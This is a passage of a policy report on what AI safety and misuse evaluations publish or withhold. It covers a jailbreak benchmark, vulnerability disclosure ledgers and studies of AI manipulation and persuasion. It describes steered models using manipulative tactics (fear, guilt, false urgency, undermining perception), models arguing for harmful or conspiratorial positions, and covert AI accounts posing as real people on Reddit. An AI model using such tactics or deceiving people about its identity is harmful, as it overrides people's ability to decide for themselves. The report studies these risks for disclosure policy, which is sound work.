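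The company also can't follow the Forum's advice to leave out a vulnerable model's name, because a model report has to identify its subject. It has to withhold the description of the weakness instead. But if it gives one line on that model and full details on others, readers would get a hint of the result from the difference.

### MLCommons and the worst realistic harm

The Forum offers general advice for tests that companies have yet to run, but MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, had to decide what to release from a finished test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) explains how MLCommons decided. The benchmark tests eight open-weight models on eleven categories of harm, including defamation, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. The testers gave each model 264 hazardous requests directly, then repeated them using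 known jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers across all the models rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. It also judged each piece of material by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not by the harm it would typically expect. Most people who looked up which model gives the most help with weapons would be researchers or customers. Under this test, MLCommons has to plan for the rare reader who wants to download that model and use it. For each category of harm, it considered:

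- how severe the harm would be
- how large its scale would be
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful purpose
- whether attackers mainly lack information, as opposed to materials
- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it would be.

The weapons category received close scrutiny because its worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and because a lack of specialist knowledge stops most attackers. MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed for this category than an average across all the models. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because the content has no lawful purpose. However, MLCommons expects to publish separate results for each model in future, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse would value them. This benefit decided the case, although all six criteria concern harm.

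In the current release, MLCommons withholds each model's results for each of the eleven categories, partly because it can't yet attach adequate margins of error to them.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | An overall grade for each model and the change in its safety under attack, plus averages across all models for each category of harm and each category of attack | Each model's results for a given category of harm or attack |
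| Attacks | The broad categories | The specific attacks, which requests they were applied to, the altered requests and the computer code |
| Scoring | The stages, the marking rules and the measured error rates | The AI models that did the marking, their instructions, and the thresholds and rules for combining their marks |

MLCommons keeps the withheld material for authorised reviewers.

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attacks. Publishing them would make misuse easier, and it would let developers train their models to pass the test. The second reason may be stronger here, because MLCommons took all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a patient attacker could find them elsewhere. Publication would still save the attacker the work of collecting and testing them.

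Averages also hide differences between models. Under attack, the models became less safe by 7.57 percentage points on average, but the three smallest became less safe by about 21 points, and three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers than they did without an attack. Readers can see these differences because MLCommons published an overall result for each model. They can't see how the models differ within the weapons category, so neither customers nor attackers can learn from this source which of the eight is weakest there.

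### A signed and dated record

The Forum's scheme does not specify who makes the decision to withhold, or how anyone could challenge it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July, proposes a procedure for both. It begins with a ladder of four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the researchers release | Closest match in the Forum's scheme |
|---|---|---|
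| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure and overall results | Public tier |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason | A sample question with the virus name blacked out |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | Trusted network |
| L3, delayed release | The fact that something is being withheld and the reason for it, with the material to follow when the risk falls | A private weakness that is waiting for a fix |

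The ladder has no level for permanent secrecy. Even at L3, researchers must announce that they are withholding something and plan to release it eventually. The Forum's private tier has no such requirement, and it includes training data and private test sets that a developer may never release. A file of hazardous biology questions, for example, may never become safe to release. Under Navaie's scheme, researchers would have to share it with vetted outsiders or state a condition for release that they might never meet.

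For each restriction, a committee would complete and sign a five-part record stating who could misuse the material and how, how plausible and how large the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would give the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Anyone could contest the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would review it.

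In the invented example, the public entry for Model B might read: "One method of bypassing safeguards. Delayed release. Review on 1 March, or when the fix is complete." Three signatures would follow. An attacker would learn very little from this entry, but because it gives a review date, a journalist could ask on 2 March what had happened.

Navaie compares the approach to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and side effects. The analogy shows that a company can protect a product while letting others inspect the evidence about it. It fits less well when the evidence itself is hazardous, such as a transcript in which a model correctly answers questions about a pathogen.

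The ladder also applies to commercial secrets, but the five-part record covers only misuse. A company that wanted to protect its prompts from competitors would have no attacker to describe, and might be tempted to invent one. The proposal would be clearer if the record required the company to state whether it was withholding details to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets. The procedure is also largely untried. Navaie reports scoring eight existing papers against the wider code of practice, but this doesn't show how a committee would handle a dispute a few days before a product launch.

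### When a model's answers reveal the test

Researchers who keep their test questions private can still publish them by accident. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) describes a project that ran into this problem with GPQA Diamond, a restricted-access set of 198 graduate-level science questions. GPQA tests general scientific knowledge, not misuse, but a private set of biology questions could leak in the same way.

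To keep the restricted questions out of its records, the project saved only the model's answers and a code identifying each prompt. Before release, a program searched the files for runs of words that matched the questions. It found 5,669 matches in 198 files and blocked the release. The model had restated the questions while reasoning towards its answers, so the saved answers contained the restricted text.

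Bahuguna split the data in two. Anyone can download a version that omits the questions and use it to reproduce every number in the paper. The raw answers are available on request, on the same terms as GPQA.

This would work less well for a misuse test. GPQA is multiple choice, so a table of chosen letters is enough to recalculate the scores. If the invented company's biologists mark written answers, an outsider can't check their marking without reading the answers, which may repeat the questions and contain hazardous advice. A search for matching words would also miss any question the model had paraphrased. A company that plans to publish transcripts therefore needs a relevant expert to read them first, and may have to restrict them altogether.

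### Reporting software flaws that nobody has fixed

When Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its evidence for the model's cybersecurity ability was a collection of real flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it would be irresponsible to give details of the unfixed flaws.

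Carlini and colleagues still published the technical details of some fixed flaws, a description of their fairly simple testing set-up, and scores that showed how capable the model was without identifying any unfixed flaw. In one test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. They disclose in a footnote that the test left out some of the browser's normal protections.

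Anthropic described some of the unfixed flaws only in general terms. In one case it gave the type of software and the broad kind of error but did not name the product. It acknowledged that withholding details made some of its claims hard to verify, and published 15 cryptographic hashes as a partial remedy. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the code, or later substitute a different file that produces the same code. Anthropic promised to publish the matching files within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the affected party.

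When Anthropic publishes a file, a reader can check it against the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash what the file contains, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could be empty.

Professional security contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues said that, if this held for the remaining findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. That is a large extrapolation from 198 reports, particularly because Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe findings first.

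### Anthropic's public ledger

In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of flaws its models had found, which then listed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 open-source projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms that Anthropic engaged had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. These later figures support the claim that the model could find many genuine flaws, but not the April estimate of how many were critical.

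The ledger reveals each flaw in stages. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, its entry shows only a hash and a date. After Anthropic sends its report, the entry also shows the flaw's status, severity and discovery date. When the disclosure deadline passes, Anthropic names the project and the kind of flaw, and publishes a file that anyone can check against the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the hashes stay on the ledger permanently, even if the company withdraws a finding. It also explains that three totals fell between October and November because many of the reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

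This is close to Navaie's delayed release, because the public can see that Anthropic is withholding something and when it started. The ledger does not name the individuals who decided, but the reason for withholding is usually the same across entries.

Outsiders have used the ledger to criticise Anthropic. In June, the security firm VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings by its 90-day deadline, and that another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days. It also argued that Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicted itself. The ten late findings are a small part of the total and may have been delayed for good reason, but an outside firm would have found them much harder to notice without published dates.

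Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has since set shorter deadlines for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a fix comes out. It will generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The policy allows exceptions, including a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already using.

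### The case against withholding

Critics can object that withholding protects people less than its supporters think, and that it hides mistakes.

Withholding details of a software flaw protects users much less once a fix is released. Before the fix, an attacker with a similar model might discover the flaw independently, but would have to do the work of finding it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. Carlini and colleagues had found that the model could do this from the public record of a flaw and its fix. Anthropic's 30-day wait therefore mainly protects users from attackers who don't have such a model.

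There are no comparable measurements for biology. Neither the Forum nor MLCommons estimates how much harm its restrictions have prevented, and prevented attacks would be hard to count. Their case for withholding details depends on expert judgement about what attackers lack. It is most convincing for specific material, such as a working method or an answer key, and weaker for a general description of how testers ran an experiment.

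Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, argue that software makers should publish their threat models, which the Forum would share only within a trusted network. They answer the objection that a threat model is a roadmap for attackers by pointing to companies and open-source projects that have published them. When Apple and Google designed their system for warning people of exposure to COVID-19, they published an account of its risks and protections. Many critics had been objecting to designs they had only imagined, and the document gave them something real to discuss. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept that companies may need to redact parts of a threat model. They think sharing one under a confidentiality agreement is better than not sharing it, but loses the assurance that comes from wide review.

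Their argument doesn't transfer fully to biology. A software threat model lists what could go wrong with a product and what its makers did about it. A full threat model for a biological weapon describes the steps an attacker would take, and the AI company can't fix most of the weaknesses those steps exploit. Their paper is also a position statement that leaves its claims for future research to test. Still, their argument supports publishing a general threat model, including the kind of attacker and the stage of the work where AI might help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from a workshop of 22 experts, where participants supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

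There is better evidence for the complaint that secrecy hides mistakes. Bahuguna found several errors by rechecking the project's own records. While recalculating results from the data without questions, Bahuguna found that the code settled tied votes differently from how the paper described. This made little difference to the results, but it shows that outsiders could catch some errors without seeing the restricted questions. Another part of the paper had no saved results behind it. When Bahuguna reran that analysis 20 times, none of its three conclusions held up in the required 16 runs, and the latest version of the paper marks all three as unsupported. Outsiders cannot find errors like these when a company keeps both its data and its methods private.

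People may also withhold information for reasons unrelated to misuse. Jackson and colleagues report a concern that anyone who discloses a risk before there is a remedy could face legal or reputational consequences. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for such disclosures, since without it organisations may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Navaie's record would not remove those reasons, but an organisation that wanted to hide an embarrassing result would have to put its name to a false record.

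Restrictions can also be wider than safety requires. Confidentiality agreements limited what partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview, could pass on, which kept useful warnings from people whose job was to defend against attacks. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners had asked for these terms, and that the company later changed them so that key information could spread more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for such a change, concerned that the programme excluded most bank supervisors.

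## Publishing results on manipulation and persuasion

The Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons and Navaie all assume that testers can find the dangerous part of a result and remove it, but manipulation evaluations rarely contain anything as easy to redact as the name of a virus. They also need human participants for the model to influence, so researchers have to protect those participants as well as the public.

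### Why rules written for biology fit badly

The risky material in these tests is ordinary language. A chatbot that talks someone into a bad investment uses much the same sentences as an honest adviser, and a reviewer could not reliably tell the two apart from the text. A manipulator would gain more from knowing which sentences worked than from the sentences alone. A conversation stored with a record of how much it changed the listener's opinion is a labeled example of successful persuasion, and a developer could train a more persuasive model on thousands of these examples.

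The harm also depends on the setting. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI model asked people to give money to Save the Children, and a fraudster could use the same approach for a fake charity. MLCommons' six criteria led to clear answers about weapons but help less here, because nearly all persuasion has a lawful purpose and people can easily read about how to persuade others. AI mainly contributes a cheap, fast persuader that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

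Many of the readers who could exploit a finding about persuasion would be acting legally. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and think powerful organisations could use AI to replace professional persuaders. The Forum's trusted network would not keep findings from such readers, because some AI developers in it, such as Google, make much of their money from advertising.

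Secrecy could also weaken the public's defences. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends the same level of security for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against stricter security because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. But people can't guard against a tactic they have never heard of, so the case for publishing general findings is stronger for manipulation than for biology.

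### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest published manipulation evaluation by an AI company came out in March 2026. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering three subjects in each of the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). They count exaggerating a danger as manipulation, for example, but not persuading someone with relevant facts and sound reasons.

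Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of three conditions, with about a third in each:

- **Explicit steering.** Participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
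- **No AI.** Participants turned over cards on the screen that mostly favoured one side.

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again, and the researchers offered them two chances to act on it, one free and one involving their bonus for taking part. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, and could then ask to speak to a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements.

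Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured, and as flipped if they crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards were promoting. They report the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. For example, 17% of the people who read the finance cards strengthened their belief, compared with 49% of those who talked to the explicitly steered model, an odds ratio of 4.76.

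The table gives the result for explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. Round brackets mark results that the researchers could not distinguish from 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Free action | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20) / (1.16) | (1.07) / (1.05) |
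| Action involving money | (1.25) / (1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16) / (1.02) |

The model changed beliefs more than actions. In the policy studies, 40% of the people who talked to the model with explicit instructions agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. In the health studies, the model had no clear effect on either action, and without explicit instructions it strengthened beliefs less than the cards did.

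Some of the gap between subjects probably comes from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their belief, so the AI had much less room to do better than it had in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the details of the funds, which could be legitimate. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate people the model manipulated from people it convinced fairly.

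Results also varied by country. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and the US on each outcome, and 22 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. A company that tests only British volunteers therefore cannot safely assume that its findings apply in India.

### Why frequent manipulation did not mean successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, or how often the model used manipulative tactics. They used another AI model to look for eight such tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without it.

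Although the explicitly steered model used these tactics more than three times as often, it was not significantly more effective on any of the four policy outcomes. Explicit steering did significantly better on one of the four outcomes in finance and two in health, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations. Policy conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that vilified another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information were more likely to. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards.

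The counts are rough. The AI judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on harder ones. On a small sample of the harder cases, its agreement with experts was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15), and ordinary people agreed with the experts even less. An unreliable judge could hide a real link between a tactic and its effect, so the findings about individual tactics are weaker than the comparison between the two steered models.

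Given these results, publishing a single headline number is risky. If a company reported only propensity, a model could look dangerous even if its clumsy appeals to guilt put people off. Reporting only efficacy could miss a model that tries to manipulate many people but seldom succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues consider the attempt itself harmful because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide.

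### How much more the paper disclosed

Google had published a shorter account of these tests four months earlier, when it released the model. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations and its model cards summarise them, but the fullest results on manipulation came later, in the research paper. The table compares the paper with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

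| | Safety report, November 2025 | Research paper, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 610, in the UK | 10,101, in the UK, US and India |
| Subjects | Opinions on an assigned topic | Public policy, finance and health |
| Steering | One condition, with manipulative tactics offered as an option | With and without instructions to manipulate |
| Efficacy | A chart of the results | Odds ratios, margins of error and counts of participants |
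| Propensity | Higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, with no rates | Rates for each condition, and the judge's accuracy |
| Comparison with an earlier model | No significant difference in efficacy from Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| Danger threshold | "CCL not reached" | Not assessed |

A CCL, or critical capability level, is Google's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. Readers need both documents to judge Google's conclusion, because only the safety report includes the verdict and the comparison with the older model. Google also says the results did not come near its alert thresholds, which are meant to give early warning of a CCL, but it doesn't disclose those thresholds, so readers can't tell whether an odds ratio of 4.76 in finance would have come close. STREAM recommends reporting this kind of figure for biology tests, and publishing a manipulation threshold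 doesn't look hazardous.

The paper reproduces the policy arguments, fund descriptions, supplement reviews, petitions and survey questions, and defines the eight tactics. It omits the instructions that steered the model, the instructions for the AI judge, and the conversations. King (2026) announced the paper in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and wrote that Google was releasing everything others would need to run studies with the same method. This should include the steering instructions, since without them nobody could repeat the two AI conditions exactly or judge how hard the researchers had pushed the model. Akbulut and colleagues say only that they aim to release their data.

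The announcement also claimed slightly more than the evidence supported. King described the work as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but noted in the same post that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### What two other teams released

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI could out-persuade skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

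In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how fast and how much it writes. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

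In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again and found that the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A campaign that read only the original results would overestimate what a single conversation can achieve.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants also had very little sense of when their partner was giving them false information. The researchers conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and run these systems. Anyone arguing for rules on AI advocacy would need this evidence, but the researchers could not have reported it without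 also telling dishonest campaigners that false claims work.

The team released its code, the data needed to reproduce its results, the exact instructions it gave the models and 24 sample conversations. It withheld the other conversations under an AI Security Institute policy against sharing transcripts with third parties. Transcripts often contain personal data. Removing names would address that, but anyone who had the transcripts and their persuasion scores could still use them to train a more persuasive model.

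The released data include measurements calculated from the conversations, such as the number of claims, so outsiders can repeat the statistics. Without the conversations, though, they can't check whether the automated fact-checker counted the claims correctly. The institute could partly solve this by letting vetted researchers read a random sample of conversations on its own computers, but it would have to change its policy.

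In April 2024, Anthropic published an experiment on how well its models' written arguments changed people's minds, and released the arguments with their persuasiveness scores. These were single short arguments, so they would be less useful for training a chatbot than thousands of full conversations. But the release included both text and its measured effect, a combination the AI Security Institute now avoids releasing.

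*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) studied persuasion between AI models, which removes the privacy problem. The researchers gave three copies of the same model a multiple-choice question, let them discuss it, and recorded whether the majority answer changed. The group abandoned a correct majority answer in 253 of 6,925 debates, and corrected a wrong one more often. The researchers also measured how easily a model changes its answer by challenging it with counterarguments of varying strength, sometimes telling it that two other AI agents agreed.

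Li and colleagues restrict access to the text they tuned to talk a model into a wrong answer, and to some data derived from the transcripts. They openly release the scoring rules, overall results and scripts that rebuild the main figures. Readers can therefore check the main finding without the restricted text, but would probably need it to repeat the exact test on a new model.

| | Released | Not released |
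|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Cards, petitions, product descriptions, survey questions, definitions of tactics, counts of outcomes | In the paper: steering instructions, the judge's instructions and the conversations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Code, data behind the results, the models' instructions, 24 conversations | All other conversations |
| Li and colleagues | Scoring rules, overall results, scripts that rebuild the main figures | Tuned misleading text, some data derived from transcripts |

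Hackenburg and colleagues published the wording that made their models persuasive, while Li and colleagues restricted theirs. Both choices are defensible. The instructions from Hackenburg's team told the model to provide a lot of information, a strategy that earlier research had already found effective, so withholding them would have achieved little. Li's team had tuned its wording to mislead, and an attacker could reuse it against AI agents that work together. Other researchers can likewise publish a general strategy that is already known, but they should restrict wording that took effort to find and has few honest uses.

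All three teams withheld most or all of the raw conversations, though they differed on almost everything else. This matters most for the Google study, because its judge agreed poorly with experts on hard cases and outsiders could settle some of that disagreement by reading the conversations.

### What researchers owe the participants

To measure real manipulation, researchers have to try to influence people, who may react differently if they know exactly what is being tried on them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore misled their participants in limited ways. People in the health studies thought they were trying out a new AI health platform, and people in the policy studies thought local non-profit groups were involved. The researchers kept the stakes low because they considered causing real harm indefensible. Afterwards, everyone watched a video and read a text explaining the deception, and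 took a compulsory quiz to check that they understood it. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by academics from outside the company, supervised the work.

Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee and a review board at the AI Security Institute. All participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

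Ethical limits like these also affect the results. Akbulut and colleagues ran extra conversations in which an AI model played the participant, partly because they could then push Gemini harder than was acceptable with real people. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of the explicitly steered responses, compared with 30.3% in the conversations with people. But simulated conversations can't show whether a real person would give in. Published efficacy scores therefore come from a model that researchers held back, which a scammer would not do. Model reports should state this limit, as they would state how many hours testers spent on prompts.

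### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum doesn't allow undisclosed AI comments. The people who argued with these accounts didn't know about the study and hadn't agreed to take part.

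The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another AI model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study after they had finished collecting data. The moderators informed members in April 2025 and complained to the university. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on general values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without asking it again. The commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

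The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first told the moderators that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Reddit threatened legal action, many academics condemned the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university said that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly in future.

By then a draft summary had circulated, which said that the AI comments had earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. News reports repeated the figure, and people still cite it. Critics stopped the paper, but the claim spread without the methods and data needed to test it.

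One argument for using the Zurich data is that the comments reached people who were spending their own time online and had no reason to please a researcher. Laboratory studies can't easily match this. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were paid volunteers and that long conversations like theirs are hard to reproduce outside a survey. Suppressing the Zurich results also doesn't help the people the researchers deceived, some of whom might prefer that the public at least learn how easily an AI account can pass as a person.

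One argument against using the results is that publishing them would encourage other teams to experiment first and apologise later, because publication is the main reward in academic life. The Declaration of Helsinki, medicine's main statement on research ethics, says that journals should not accept reports of research that breaks its principles. The people on the forum never had the chance to refuse or withdraw. Even a cleaned dataset could identify them, because anyone can search for the text of a public post.

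The data may also be less useful than the researchers hoped. People who post on r/changemyview have invited others to change their minds, so their responses may not reflect those of ordinary voters. Researchers running a covert study can't ask users why an argument worked or confirm that they were human.

OpenAI had also used r/changemyview to test its models. It had them write replies to existing posts, then asked paid evaluators to compare those replies with human ones. None of the AI replies appeared on Reddit, and the moderators cited this work as proof that researchers did not need to experiment on unwitting people. OpenAI's method measures whether evaluators find an argument persuasive, which is a weaker test than whether someone changes their own mind.

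On balance, the case against publishing the full study is stronger, particularly now that large experiments with consenting participants exist. But the university could still publish an independent account of the methods, the oversight failures and the overall result with its margin of error, leaving out comments and user data. Readers could then judge the "three to six times" claim without the researchers gaining a normal publication.

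The usual rules for withholding would not have helped with the Zurich study. Navaie's five-part record covers who could misuse a finding and how, but the objection to the study was about how the researchers obtained their findings. Journals and AI companies need a separate entry for objections of this kind. Without it, a reader who learns that a persuasion study was withheld can't tell whether the results are dangerous or the experiment was improper.

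### Which companies test and publish

Persuasion was originally one of four risk categories in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, and OpenAI rated every major model on it at that time. It rated GPT-4o and o1 "medium". The framework barred the release of any model whose rating stayed "high" after safeguards. In OpenAI's tests on r/changemyview posts, o1's arguments were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90% of human replies.

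In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. The revised framework tracks severe risks whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy, and opinions usually shift too slowly to fit that description. OpenAI's report on o3, published the next day, had no persuasion rating.

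These measures could reduce misuse, and the public would learn about the influence operations that OpenAI catches. But outsiders would have to rely on other sources to learn how persuasive each new model is.

Google moved in the opposite direction five months later. Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September, and first reported results against it in November, for Gemini 3 Pro. A model would reach the level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google kept this level in the April 2026 version of the framework, but still describes it as exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google and OpenAI seem to agree that harm from manipulation develops slowly. OpenAI responded by no longer tracking it as a severe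 risk, while Google tracks it but recommends less costly security than for models that could automate AI research.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. This has given other developers a reason to test for it, but they don't necessarily publish detailed results. Akbulut and colleagues list Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers whose public documents refer to manipulation or related ideas. Their examples include OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave and contains no test scores. Among the leading companies, Google has given by far the most detailed recent account of a manipulation test on people.

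Outside groups fill some of the gap and name the models they test. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested how often models try to persuade someone on harmful or conspiratorial subjects. In August 2025 tests, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of clearly harmful cases. In a later round, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on indisputably harmful subjects, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor.

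Naming the models helps propagandists choose one, which is the risk that led MLCommons to withhold each model's results on weapons. The risk is smaller for persuasion, since anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a chatbot will argue for a conspiracy theory. Naming the models also puts pressure on companies to improve. But a test of whether models try to persuade does not measure whether anybody believed the argument. The results also may not apply beyond the subjects tested, since *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found that models that manipulate most in one task may do so least in another.

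Google's safety report gives a more favourable picture of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Both accounts could be true, because a model can write a polite argument for a terrible position that a classifier wouldn't mark as overtly harmful. Google's report doesn't name the testers, give the rate or include a sample prompt, so readers can't tell whether the two tests disagree.

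## Comparison gates: when results may be set side by side

MLCommons runs AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark with more than 24,000 test prompts in each language. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to compare an official result only with other official results from the same benchmark, version and language. When the company quotes a grade, it must state the system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and the date it looked up the result.

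The guidelines also forbid companies to publish unofficial results. MLCommons offers practice tests that companies can run themselves, one of which uses the same private grader as the official test. Without the ban, a company could take a practice test ten times and advertise its best run. Staff may discuss practice scores within their company if they label them unofficial. A company may combine several official results into one figure if it cites each result and explains its method, but MLCommons doesn't endorse the combined figure.

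These are conditions for using the AILuminate name, so they bind only people who want to quote that benchmark. They don't apply to a developer that compares its new and previous models on its own test.

### The Resilience Gap and the missing margins of error

The jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons published in October 2026 compares each model with itself. The Resilience Gap is the difference between a model's results on plain hazardous requests and on the same requests reworked with jailbreaks:

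Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

Both conditions use the same underlying requests, grader and marking rules, so the gap between them shows how much the jailbreaks changed the model's behaviour. Across all eight models, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

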